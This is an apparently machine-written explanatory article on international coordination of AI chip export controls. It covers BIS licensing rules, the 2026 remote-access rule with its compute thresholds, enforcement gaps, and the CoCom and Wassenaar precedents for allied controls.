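# International Coordination of AI Governance and the Gaps Left by National Rules

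## What is controlled, and how one country's rule reaches another

International coordination of AI governance is states' effort to make their rules on advanced AI fit together, so that what one state forbids does not simply happen in another. Most rules in force are national, but the industry spans many countries. A company in California designs a chip, a factory in Taiwan makes it, a data centre in Malaysia houses it, and a developer in Beijing may rent it by the hour.

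The United States has gone furthest in restricting this trade, mainly through export controls. These require a seller to get a government licence before sending certain goods, software or technology to certain places or people, or for certain uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls, which mainly target China. According to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), they aim to limit China's access to technology for modernising its military. AI is relevant because models trained on advanced chips can help design weapons and surveillance systems.

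### Four things that states restrict

The supply chain starts with chipmaking equipment. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits, and a few Japanese and American companies supply most of the other advanced tools. The Dutch, Japanese and American governments can therefore stop most of this trade, and their restrictions have been roughly aligned. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) describes the American additions of October 2023 as an apparent attempt to match Dutch and Japanese restrictions. The machines are also hard to smuggle, because the largest are the size of a bus and they need the maker's engineers to install and service them.

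AI chips are the processors that data centres use to train and run models. Nvidia and AMD, both American, design most of the leading ones. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and much of the fast memory packed beside the processor comes from South Korea. The United States can control the supply of chips through the companies that design them, and Taiwan and South Korea could do so through the factories. A finished chip sells for tens of thousands of dollars and is far easier to move across a border than a lithography machine because it fits in one hand.

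Customers can also rent compute, the processing power itself, without owning any hardware. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes remote access as the use of chips in another company's data centre, typically by renting capacity there. Only data cross the border. The host country has physical power over the data centre, while the country that sold the chips has only the conditions it attached to the sale. Hosting has spread quickly. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand entered lists of the top ten importers of AI chips as US controls on China tightened. Some of those chips served Chinese customers remotely and some were probably shipped on to China, but import figures alone cannot separate the two.

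The last item is the trained model, which is a file of numbers called weights. American and Chinese companies develop most frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of their time. If a developer keeps the weights on its own servers, it can refuse customers, and its government can order it to do so. If it publishes the weights, making the model open-weight, anyone can download and run it, and no government can recall the copies. Thieves can also copy unpublished weights over a network or onto a drive.

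The controlled item gets lighter at each step from the machine to the model, and more people could move it unnoticed. This is probably part of why hardware controls came first and have lasted, while the one American attempt to license the export of weights, described below, never had any practical effect.

### From the item list to the licence

An exporter first checks whether the item is on the Commerce Control List, where each entry has a code. AI chips fall under 3A090, and computers and servers that contain them fall under 4A090.

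Whether a chip belongs there depends largely on a number called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × R × b

Here R is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second, and b is the bit length of the numbers it works on. A multiply-accumulate is one multiplication followed by one addition, a step that AI software repeats over and over. The factor of 2 counts the multiplication and the addition separately. Multiplying by b puts arithmetic at different bit lengths on one scale, so a chip that handles 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit numbers gets the same score for both.

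NVIDIA's data sheet for the H100, a chip that went on sale in 2022, lists 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second. That figure, marked with an asterisk, assumes "sparsity", a shortcut in which the chip skips over zeros. According to *H100*, the University of Tübingen's specification page for its own computing cluster, the values without sparsity are half as large, which brings the figure down to 1,979. The data sheet counts multiplication and addition separately, so R is half of that, 989.5, and the TPP is 2 × 989.5 × 8 = 15,832. The 16-bit figures and the table in National Law Review give the same result. A buyer who used the data sheet's 3,958 without adjusting for sparsity would get twice the correct TPP.

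The controls also depend on the destination. BIS sorts countries into groups, and the most important here is D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Groups D:1 and D:4 add states such as Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam.

The exporter then checks the end user. Some companies are named on a blacklist, the Entity List. Since October 2023, a headquarters test has also applied, so a branch in Kuala Lumpur counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is headquartered in Beijing. *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (Mondaq, 2023) explains the test as a way to stop companies from getting chips through foreign subsidiaries.

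An item that could otherwise be exported freely may need a licence because of how the buyer will use it, for instance to build a supercomputer in China. These end-use controls depend on what the seller knows, but "knowledge" in the regulations includes awareness that such a use is highly probable, so choosing not to ask does not protect a seller.

If the answers show that a licence is required and no exception applies, the exporter applies to BIS. The outcome then depends heavily on the review policy, which may be a presumption of approval, a presumption of denial or a case-by-case review. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain exports to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The change covered chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200,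 which has the same TPP as the H100, qualifies, but its B200, at about 36,000, does not. The licence requirement itself did not change, but BIS expected about 100 more applications a year because it reasoned that companies are more likely to apply when refusal is not the default.

### How the rule reaches a foreign sale

Suppose a trading firm in Singapore sells an H100 chip that Nvidia designed in California and TSMC made in Taiwan. The chip may never enter the United States, but American law can still apply to it in two ways.

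Re-export rules are the simpler of the two. US-origin goods remain subject to the regulations after they leave the country. A shipment from one foreign country to another is a "reexport", a handover within one foreign country is a "transfer (in-country)", and either can need a licence, just as the first export did. If TSMC had made the chip at its Arizona plant, these rules alone would cover it.

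For a chip from Taiwan, Washington relies on the foreign direct product rule. It applies US controls to a foreign-made item because of the technology that went into making it. BIS's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* contain a version for advanced computing with a product test and a destination test. An item on the chip list meets the product test in either of two ways:

- It is the "direct product" of listed technology or software that is subject to US rules, such as certain chip-design software.
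- It comes from a plant in which an essential piece of equipment is itself the direct product of such American technology or software. Testing equipment counts as essential.

Few advanced chip factories operate without any American tools or software, so in practice the product test covers nearly every leading AI chip. The destination test was narrower in November 2024, when it covered only shipments to the D groups (except US allies) and to companies anywhere in the world that failed the headquarters test. It now applies worldwide, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the latest rule keeps that scope. The H100 in the example is therefore subject to US regulations from the moment it leaves the factory.

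Being subject to the regulations does not always mean needing a licence. Whether the Singapore firm needs one depends on the questions above, and the answer changes with the buyer. If the buyer is a company in Shenzhen, the firm must apply for a licence, and the application faces a presumption of denial. The softer policy of January 2026 does not apply, because it covers only exports from the United States, so identical chips bound for the same customer are reviewed differently depending on where they are shipped from. Under the headquarters test, a Malaysian subsidiary of the Shenzhen company is treated the same way as its parent. If the buyer is a Malaysian-owned data centre, the destination alone has required a licence since November 2026.

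In each case the legal duty falls on a firm that is not American, for a sale between two foreign parties. BIS can threaten the firm with fines and, perhaps worse for a chip dealer, the loss of access to American goods, but it cannot enter the firm's warehouse without Singapore's consent.

### The American rules from 2022 to 2026

- **October 2022.** BIS puts AI chips, and computers that contain them, under licence for China, together with chipmaking equipment and supercomputer uses.
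- **October 2023.** The licence requirement for chips spreads to more than 40 countries and the headquarters test arrives. BIS also drops a chip's connection speed as a criterion and adds "performance density", so that buyers cannot get round the limit by combining many smaller chips.
- **January 2025.** In the last days of the Biden administration, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* sets up worldwide licensing for chips, with terms that vary by country. It also adds a list entry for model weights. As Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025) sets out, the entry covered closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations, and it had a foreign direct product rule of its own, which could reach a model trained abroad on controlled chips.
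- **May 2025.** On 13 May, two days before most of these duties were to start, BIS announces that it will not enforce them. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* records the promise of a replacement at some later date.
- **November 2026.** On the 19th BIS publishes a rule on remote access, which requires licences for chips in foreign data centres that rent large amounts of compute to Chinese companies, and formally withdraws most of the 2025 framework. BIS's *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls* speaks of "super intelligence (SI)" chips. US federal documents have used that term in place of "artificial intelligence" since October 2026, and it implies nothing about capability.

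Morrison Foerster sees a clear long-term expansion of the controls, though one that came "in fits and starts". That seems right for the range of countries and transactions covered. It fits less well with the easing of controls on the H200 in January 2026, or with the entry for model weights, which existed on paper for 22 months and was then removed.

### Two kinds of gap

The word "loophole" covers two situations in this field. In one, no rule applies. Renting computing power was long the standard example. WilmerHale quotes earlier BIS advice that "the service of providing computational capacity would not be subject to the EAR" (Export Administration Regulations). It therefore appeared that a Chinese company could lawfully use an H100 in Johor, even if it could not lawfully buy one. Model weights are again in a similar position now that they are no longer on the control list.

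In the other situation, a rule applies but nobody enforces it. If the Singapore firm quietly sells its H100 to Shenzhen, it breaks US law, but the law can be enforced only if someone finds out. BIS officials make end-use checks, in which they visit a site to see whether an item is at the location listed in the paperwork, but they need the host government's permission. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items to China* describes a power the United States gave itself in October 2022 to tighten restrictions on companies in countries whose governments prevent such checks. This puts pressure on a government only if it cares about those restrictions. BIS can also choose not to enforce a rule. The 2025 framework remained in the regulations for a year and a half after BIS publicly said it would not enforce it.

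Regulators and lawyers can disagree about whether a past trade was legal. BIS now maintains that its 2023 rule already covered a data centre whose main user was a Chinese company. If BIS is right, part of the old rental trade was an offence that went unpunished, not a lawful business. Morrison Foerster call the agency's assertions about past deployments contestable, and the agency's own earlier advice on computing services supports that view.

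The two kinds of gap need different remedies. A state can close the first kind by writing a rule, and the United States can do this alone for almost any AI chip in the world. Closing the second kind takes inspectors, customs records and courts in the places where the chips are. Each time the United States extends a rule to foreign conduct, it also adds to what somebody abroad must police, so a gap of the first kind can turn into one of the second.

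There are four views on what to do about this. The first is that a country with a strong enough hold over the technology can act alone. The second is that allied suppliers have to share the controls. The third favors an agreement that includes rivals, above all China, and the fourth favors widening access instead of denying it. The disagreement is over whose cooperation a state needs when it cannot enforce its own restriction, and whether the restriction is still worth having given the concessions those others will demand.

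## The case for one country acting alone

The argument for acting alone starts from the American hold over chip design and chipmaking tools. Writers on trade call such a position a chokepoint because everyone has to pass through it and only a few firms hold it. A proposed amendment on file with the House Rules Committee (2026) would record as the view of Congress that "the United States and its allies" lead in advanced chips, their production, and the equipment and software used to make them.

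The words "and its allies" are a problem for the case for acting alone, because the lithography machines are Dutch and the leading factories are Taiwanese. Supporters of acting alone usually reply that the foreign direct product rule gives Washington leverage over those parts of the supply chain too. The US does penalize foreign companies that break its rules. In June 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security announced a $36 million penalty against Robert Bosch, the German engineering group, over shipments to Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip company.

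This view does not depend on the chokepoint lasting. In 2014, China adopted a policy of building a world-leading industry in every part of the chip supply chain by 2030, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*. China was therefore trying to replace its foreign suppliers eight years before the United States imposed its first broad controls on AI chips. Critics can fairly answer that the controls speed up this replacement, because a Chinese company that cannot buy from Nvidia has a much stronger reason to accept a worse domestic chip. But if the American hold on chip supply is going to weaken either way, waiting for governments to negotiate an agreement would leave it unused for years while it weakened.

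Negotiation is slow partly because any participant can hold out. A country that acts alone avoids foreign vetoes, though its own agencies can still delay or block a rule. BIS put its latest rule on public display on 16 November 2026 and had it in force three days later, with comments open until January. No foreign government had to agree, and Congress did not vote. But BIS had promised a replacement for the 2025 framework eighteen months earlier, and the delay came from inside the American government. BIS's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule, which WilmerHale takes as a sign that agencies were split over whether to issue it at all.

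The last part of the argument is that a partial control now is better than a complete one later. Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy at the National Security Council under President Biden, told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on China, that the new rule was imperfect but closed several real loopholes. A smuggler who has to find another route loses time and money even if he succeeds, while a treaty still under negotiation does not slow him down.

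The Trump administration prefers to act alone because it objects to a body in which other states get a say. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to take central control of AI, and in September 2026 the administration again rejected worldwide regulation at the UN. However, the administration has just written a rule with worldwide reach, so it does not object to such rules in themselves.

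Acting alone lets the United States loosen chip export controls as well as tighten them. The Bureau of Industry and Security describes the country as committed to "the global adoption of American technology" for legitimate commercial purposes. In 2026 Washington eased the review of H200 sales to China. It also approved the government of the United Arab Emirates and certain companies to receive AI chips there without a licence. In the same announcement, the Bureau noted that the Emirates had reaffirmed a promise of matching investments in American data infrastructure. Such bargains would be much harder to strike if Washington had to clear each exemption with allies or rivals.

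### How section 744.24 works

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is the fullest example so far of one state regulating what happens inside data centres abroad. It took effect on 19 November 2026 as an interim final rule, which is binding while the agency still collects comments. Its main addition is section 744.24, an end-use control on chips whose computing power Chinese companies rent.

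Suppose an operator in Osaka wants to buy 2,000 H100s. Japan is not among the countries for which the destination alone triggers a licence requirement, so whether the sale needs a licence depends on section 744.24. The section covers the AI chips and servers on the control list, other products that contain such chips, and the associated software and technology, but not high-bandwidth memory sold separately. Foreign products with only a small share of American parts normally fall outside the regulations, but the section removes that exemption. Morrison Foerster describes the new control as a "see-through" provision, under which a covered American chip remains subject to the control even inside a foreign server.

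The seller next has to consider the operator's customers. It needs a licence if it has "knowledge" that the data centre receiving the chips provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 TPP of access to companies that the headquarters test ties to Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. National Law Review counts 22 embargoed countries, including China, Russia and Iran. Only the computing power available to those companies counts towards the total, so the seller can leave out chips that the Osaka operator rents to Japanese universities.

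If the operator plans to rent 600 H100s to a developer in Shenzhen, the total is 600 × 15,832, or about 9.5 million TPP, and the rental needs no licence under this section. If it also plans to rent the developer 200 more at a second site in Tokyo, the total rises to about 12.7 million, provided the two sites are "linked". Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) quotes the definition, under which networking lets linked sites "share resources, balance workloads, and replicate data as a unified whole". An operator therefore cannot avoid the threshold by dividing one cluster between several buildings.

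According to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), the section also applies to intermediaries, meaning customers that have no Chinese ties of their own but train or supply models for a Chinese company.

The seller has to collect evidence of all this. BIS expects it to obtain the data centre's own know-your-customer checks, which should establish whether people or companies in the listed countries directly or indirectly own or control any of the customers. According to National Law Review, the preamble explains that this is meant to stop companies from avoiding the rule through restructurings and spin-offs. If the Osaka operator will not or cannot provide the information, BIS presumes that the seller has "knowledge" until the seller resolves the doubt. This is a considerable change from the ordinary standard, which required the seller to notice warning signs, because a missing answer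 now counts as a warning sign.

A chip lasts for years, and its users can change in that time. If the Shenzhen developer starts with 600 H100s in Osaka and asks for 800 a year later, no chip moves and Nvidia may never hear of it. BIS still treats the new use as a "transfer (in-country)", and the operator must get a licence before agreeing to it. WilmerHale points out that this duty falls on whoever holds the hardware, even an operator that had no part in importing it, and that American companies' foreign data centres are not exempt. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that suppliers who ship without a licence must tell the recipient about this duty.

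Many data centres were already renting to Chinese companies when the rule appeared. Those that provided a "significant" volume must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". BIS does not define "significant", though A&O Shearman thinks more than 12 million TPP is a reasonable reading. More fundamentally, according to WilmerHale, BIS does not identify the prohibition that such a licence would lift.

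There is one exception, for "commercial recommender systems", which an online shop or social media company uses only to rank, filter or suggest products, services or content. A system that generates text, images, audio, video or software does not qualify. The supplier must report the arrangement to BIS. The Shenzhen developer could rent all 2,000 chips in Osaka to rank videos in a feed, but it would lose the exception if it also used them to train a chatbot at night, when fewer people are watching. BIS says recommenders do not pose the same security threat, but the chips are identical, so enforcing the exception depends on someone being able to tell what the customer runs on them.

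BIS reviews applications under the section case by case and allows no licence exceptions. It can also notify a company that a particular sale needs a licence, whatever the company has concluded.

### What 12 million TPP can train

BIS did not convert its threshold into hardware, but National Law Review did:

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12,000,000 TPP |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
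| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 4 |

The B200 and B300 belong to Nvidia's Blackwell series, and McGuire rounds the limit to 200 of the most powerful Blackwell chips or 800 H100s. This is a small installation. At 700 watts each, 758 H100s draw about half a megawatt before cooling, whereas in its May 2025 guidance BIS had directed exporters' attention to data centres above 10 megawatts. The 2025 framework would have allowed each customer 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, more than twice the new figure. For a company wondering whether it will need a licence, the threshold is, as WilmerHale puts it, "notably low".

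Whether it is low for somebody who wants to train a model depends on how many operations such a cluster can perform. An H100 has a peak rate of about 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Training runs reach only part of the peak because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 38 to 43 per cent for its largest model, so 40 per cent is a fair assumption. Ninety days are 7,776,000 seconds, and the total is:

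758 × 989.5 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.3 × 10^24 operations

Meta reports that training its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model took 3.8 × 10^25 operations, about 16 times as many. The cluster at the threshold would need four years to train it. That model came out in 2024, and McGuire says that training or running frontier models now takes thousands, tens of thousands, or perhaps hundreds of thousands of chips.

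A Chinese model makes the threshold look less strict. DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the model's full training at 2.788 million chip-hours on the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower connections between chips but about the same speed at AI arithmetic. In 90 days, 758 chips provide 1.64 million chip-hours, so they could repeat the run in about five months. DeepSeek-V3 was among the strongest open-weight models when it was released at the end of 2024. A developer that stays within the licence-free limit therefore cannot train a current frontier model but can still train a capable model of an older generation.

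The threshold also caps how many chips a customer can use at once, but not for how long. Over a full year the same cluster could perform about 9.5 × 10^24 operations. Because BIS adds up access at one data centre or a linked group, a Chinese company could perhaps rent just under the limit from each of several unrelated operators. Connecting those clusters for a single training run would probably make them "linked", but the company would not need to connect them to serve customers or run separate experiments. Morrison Foerster advises industry to comment on the level of the threshold and the way BIS adds up access, so the final version may differ.

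### Five countries, the foundries and the threat of penalties

Section 744.24 covers renting, while another part of the rule covers chips that are diverted after sale. AI chips now need a licence to be shipped to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil because BIS sees an "unacceptable risk of diversion" there, and the Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting other officials. McGuire thinks Brazil is on the list because it is building large data centres for ByteDance (the Chinese company behind TikTok) and other customers.

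BIS judges these applications case by case too. National Law Review (2026) reports that BIS will consider how well the country's own export controls work and how closely its government cooperates on enforcement. A data-centre company's licence in Kuala Lumpur may therefore depend partly on what the Malaysian customs service does.

Recipients with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent need no licence under this part of the rule. Instead, their suppliers must send BIS a monthly report listing the parties and their parents, the destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. The exemption probably makes sense for enforcement, because BIS can reach an American parent company at home. It also gives American cloud companies an advantage over local competitors in all five countries.

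The foundry provisions concern a Chinese company that designs its own AI chip and pays a factory abroad to make it. A manufacturer cannot always tell what an advanced chip is for, so BIS presumes it is a data-centre chip and subject to control. Manufacturers could previously rebut this presumption if the designer was on an approved or authorised list, or if a trusted factory or packaging company confirmed that the chip had too few transistors to be an AI processor. The new rule removes the transistor-count options if the designer or its parent is in China, another country in the D groups or one of the five newly listed countries. McGuire's example is Xiaomi, which would now need a licence to have an advanced smartphone chip made at TSMC.

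This also affects companies that nobody meant to target. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) warns that chip designers in Israel cannot qualify as "authorized", because Israel is outside the country groups the rule accepts, and that they face immediate disruption unless they already have approved status. Israel is an American ally with a large chip-design industry. A government that had consulted its partners might have learned this before the rule took effect.

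Finally, BIS threatens countries that "tolerate evasion" of the rule. They could face import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips, and a lower status in the American export control system, and the foreign companies and people involved could be blacklisted or temporarily banned from receiving exports. BIS is in effect admitting that it needs cooperation from host countries, which Washington chose not to negotiate and is trying to obtain through threats. Host governments may not give in, but the threat of import restrictions has more force against countries that sell a lot to the United States.

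### Disputes over law, knowledge and enforcement

BIS calls section 744.24 "a logical extension of existing controls", which could still mean the section is new. It makes a stronger, disputed claim about the 2023 control, section 744.23. In the preamble, quoted by Holland & Knight, BIS asserts that this control "has never been limited" to shipments where a Chinese company is the recipient or end user. BIS counts a company as the main remote user if it has more than half of a data centre's computing power, whatever the data centre's size. A data centre with 300 H100s that rents 200 of them to one Shenzhen developer is far below 12 million TPP, but on BIS's reading the sale of those chips already needed a licence.

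BIS's account of 2023 is hard to reconcile with the record. Legal 500 traces the agency's earlier advice on computing services to an opinion of January 2009, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill Congress has not passed that would give the agency power over remote access. WilmerHale infers that BIS thought it needed the new statute. Jones Day and most other law firms describe the rule as closing a gap, but there would have been little gap to close if BIS were right about 2023.

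BIS has a better defence than the claim about the past. The old opinions dealt with renting as a service, while section 744.24 mostly applies to the sale of hardware. A company that ships an H100 to Osaka is exporting by any definition, and BIS has long made licences depend on what the buyer will do with the goods. This defence works well for new sales but less well for a chip that has been in its rack for two years, because the only new event is then a rental contract, which BIS has to call a transfer. If somebody challenges the rule in court, the duties on sellers look fairly safe and the duties on operators much less so.

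BIS tells companies that broke the 2023 control, under its current interpretation, to disclose this voluntarily, even though its published advice appeared to permit what they did. McGuire thinks applying this interpretation retroactively sends a strong signal and could be used against Megaspeed, a company he describes as supplying computing power to China. But it also gives operators who relied on the earlier advice a reason to doubt future guidance from BIS.

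Another objection is that the rule relies on what sellers know. Nvidia or a server maker learns about the Shenzhen developer from the operator, who learns about it from the developer's own paperwork. The rule presumes against sellers who get no answer, but a complete and false answer may satisfy everyone. Indirect access is even harder to detect. If a Singaporean start-up rents 1,000 H100s and trains a model for a client in Beijing, the operator sees an ordinary local customer. The reply is that export controls have always worked this way, and that the duty to ask creates documents, so a customer who lies leaves evidence and an operator can no longer say that nobody asked.

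The burden of asking falls largely on companies outside the United States, which had no say in the rule and often no part in the original purchase. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites may need to separate the computing power they rent to Chinese customers from the rest. Defenders of the rule can answer that nobody has to buy American chips, and that anyone who buys them accepts the conditions. That is fair for chips bought from now on, but operators who bought under the old advice accepted different conditions.

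Even the rule's supporters have doubts about its enforcement. McGuire says that the Trump administration had not been enforcing the anti-smuggling rules it inherited. He also expects smugglers to move from Malaysia to places such as Nepal or Bhutan, and Chinese renters to move to data centres in the United States, which the rule does not cover. To address smuggling, he argues that Washington should at least know about every purchase of AI chips worth hundreds of millions of dollars, anywhere in the world. The worldwide licensing that this rule formally withdraws would have provided something close to that.

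BIS does have one strong instrument, the power to block an operator's next purchase. An operator that wants Nvidia's newest chips every year or two needs to keep its access to them, and BIS can end that access by dealing with a handful of suppliers, without sending an inspector anywhere. This should work on large, growing data-centre companies. It has much less effect on a shell company that buys once, resells and dissolves, or on an operator content with the chips it has.

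It also works only if people expect the policy to last. Julian Gewirtz, who directed China policy at the National Security Council under Biden, told ChinaTalk he thought the Treasury and the Council were credited to show that the rule would last, because the Commerce Department had little credibility left. He worried that President Trump, about to travel to China, seemed hardly aware that his administration had issued it. Chinese negotiators will ask Trump to weaken the rule, and he could agree without consulting anyone. Operators abroad have already seen BIS abandon the 2025 framework, so some will probably wait before spending money to comply with this rule.

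## The case for shared controls among allied suppliers

The threat of import restrictions may push a host government to enforce American rules, but its own inspectors and courts will still do the work. Supporters of shared controls would involve that government from the start. They want the countries that make AI chips and the countries that house them to adopt one set of rules, which each would enforce on its own territory.

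The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the US licensing system, already describes multilateral controls as the most effective. BIS's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024) cites that passage and makes a similar point about controls that supplier countries adopt together.

Allied suppliers' controls are only about as effective as the weakest among them, because a restricted buyer needs only one supplier. If Japan, South Korea and Germany check every customer and a fourth country checks none, the buyer goes to the fourth, and the checks in the other three only inconvenience it.

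### An invented example with three routes

In this hypothetical example, a restricted buyer wants 100 units at list price and buys one fewer for each 1% added to the price. It can buy through country A, which adds 10%, country B, which adds 15%, or country C, which adds 60%, and it uses the cheapest route still open.

| Routes closed | Cheapest route left | Extra cost | Units bought |
|---|---|---:|---:|
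| None | A | 10% | 90 |
| B only | A | 10% | 90 |
| A only | B | 15% | 85 |
| A and B | C | 60% | 40 |

Closing A alone removes 5 units and closing B alone removes none, but closing both removes 50. If B acted first, its officials would see no result, and domestic critics could fairly say the policy had failed. If A acted first, traders in B would gain 85 units of business, which would give B a reason to stay out. A and B can cut the trade by more than half without C, so the group needs to include only the countries with cheap routes.

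The example leaves out several factors, including capacity. Suppose A can handle only 30 units, so the buyer sends 30 through A and 55 through B. Closing A would not reduce the total, because B would take over the 30 units. Closing only B would cut the total from 85 units to 40, with 30 going through A and 10 through C. The main concern is therefore the cheapest country with spare capacity, which may well be a large data-centre host rather than a small smuggling port.

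Demand may also respond less to price than the example assumes. A developer with billions to spend might pay 60% extra and buy almost as many chips, so closing the routes through A and B would mainly raise its spending. A good domestic chip would make demand respond more to price. Enforcement also tends to raise the extra cost gradually rather than close a route outright, and smugglers lower that cost again with practice. Finally, the example leaves out the lawful sales that A and B lose when they tighten controls.

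### What a shared system would contain

A complete system would have six parts:

- A common item list makes the same chip subject to a licence in every member country. Without one, a dealer ships from whichever member has left the chip off its list.
- Mutual recognition of licences lets goods that one member has approved move on to another without a second application. For companies this is the main benefit of membership, and it frees officials to look at trade with outsiders.
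- Shared end-user data let a licensing officer in Seoul know that The Hague refused the same buyer last month, perhaps under another company name.
- Common customer checks oblige every operator to ask who owns a customer and who will use the computing power, so that a developer in Shenzhen cannot shop around for the operator that asks least.
- Joint enforcement brings customs records, inspections and witnesses from several countries into one case. A chip that travels from Taiwan through Singapore to Malaysia leaves part of its trail in each.
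- Compensation goes to members whose companies give up sales. It could take the form of investment, guaranteed purchases or first call on new chips.

Some of these parts do harm if adopted without the others. If members recognise each other's licences but check customers to different standards, a buyer who passes the weakest member's checks can buy from all the rest.

Joint enforcement looks weak at present. Singapore has been investigating sales of AI servers that may have ended up with Chinese customers, and it says American authorities gave it limited assistance, according to *The Nvidia Affair*, a November 2026 opinion piece in Eurasia Review. If Singapore's account is right, Washington was giving little help to a country that was trying to do what Washington now demands of host countries under threat of penalties. The same piece says Malaysia is considering a law to monitor its data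 centres and their use of advanced chips. Malaysian inspectors would be far better placed than BIS to notice server racks disappearing from a building in Johor, but they would need to know which buyers BIS already suspects.

### CoCom, Wassenaar and the weakest member

The closest precedent is the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which the United States and its allies used to restrict trade with the Soviet bloc and China from 1949 to 1994. It met in Paris and operated without a treaty. By the end, its 17 members were all of NATO except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. They kept common lists of arms, nuclear goods and industrial goods with military uses. A member that wanted to sell a listed item to a communist country generally had to ask the others for an exception, and any one of them could refuse.

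CoCom left enforcement to each government, and its best-known failure was one of enforcement. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine, a Japanese toolmaker, sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines that could make quieter submarine propellers. The Norwegian company Kongsberg supplied the controllers. Toshiba Machine told the Japanese authorities that the machines were simpler models, and the authorities allowed the export. The case became public only in 1987. CoCom's common list and veto did not stop the sale because nobody checked the false description. A rule that relies on what AI-chip sellers learn from their customers' paperwork has the same weakness.

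Neutral countries such as Austria and Switzerland could buy Western technology and resell it, so the United States offered easier licensing to non-members that adopted comparable controls. It revived a version of this offer in 2024.

Critics of shared lists say that if every member must approve a list, it will contain only what the most reluctant member can accept. CoCom's history gives this criticism some support. During the Korean War, its members agreed on stricter limits for China than for the Soviet Union. Britain, which wanted to trade with China, dropped the stricter limits in 1957, and most other members followed, while the United States kept its own embargo.

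The weaknesses of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which replaced CoCom in 1996, support the case for shared controls among allied suppliers. The arrangement covers conventional arms and dual-use goods (civilian goods with military uses). Its roughly 40 member states agree on control lists by consensus, but each decides which sales to license. One member may approve a sale that another has refused, though it is supposed to tell the others if the item is among the more sensitive ones. Russia, a founding member, still belongs and can block any addition to the lists, even though Western export controls now target it. Agreed changes also take time to become law. BIS's *Federal Register Notices 2017* (2017) records the US rule implementing changes that members agreed at their 2016 meeting. AI chips can go through most of a product generation in that time.

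Shared lists tend to be weaker than the keenest member wants, as critics say, but that member's own list may restrict buyers even less if they can go elsewhere. In the earlier invented example, if A and B agree on a compromise that raises the extra cost of their routes to only 40%, the buyer gets 60 units, whereas a complete ban by A alone leaves it with 85. A would do at least as well alone only if the compromise raised the extra cost of both routes to no more than 15%.

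A shared list can also serve as a minimum, with members free to add their own national controls. Who belongs seems to matter most. Seventeen Cold War allies kept up long control lists for decades even though each had a veto, but a group that includes Russia and decides by consensus is unlikely to agree on new chip controls.

### The exception of September 2024

With its September 2024 rule, BIS avoided the consensus problem by acting without a vote. Several partner governments had already adopted national controls on certain new technologies, and BIS matched them. The rule required a licence for worldwide exports of some chipmaking equipment, quantum computers, 3D-printing equipment and the know-how for gate-all-around transistors, the type used in the newest chips. It waived the licence for countries with equivalent controls in their own law.

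The waiver, called License Exception IEC (for "implemented export controls"), applies item by item. BIS lists the countries that qualify for each item in a table on its website, which it updates as governments pass new controls. A country that restricts quantum computers but not etching machines gets the waiver for quantum computers only. Without the waiver, an exporter has to apply for a license. BIS presumes approval for a group of close partners and denial for China and other countries of concern, and it decides the rest case by case.

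BIS said in the rule that these items were not yet on the list of "the relevant multilateral regime" (Wassenaar, for goods of this kind) and that it would seek to add them. Barker's *Commerce Implements Export Controls on Semiconductor, Additive Manufacturing, and Quantum Computing Items*, a commentary from the law firm Arnold & Porter, calls the result "a new plurilateral control regime". It notes that BIS delayed the quantum controls by 60 days for exports to Wassenaar members, but not to Russia. *Qualms About Quantum*, from the law firm ArentFox Schiff, reports that the first countries to qualify for the waiver were Australia, Japan and close allies in Western Europe.

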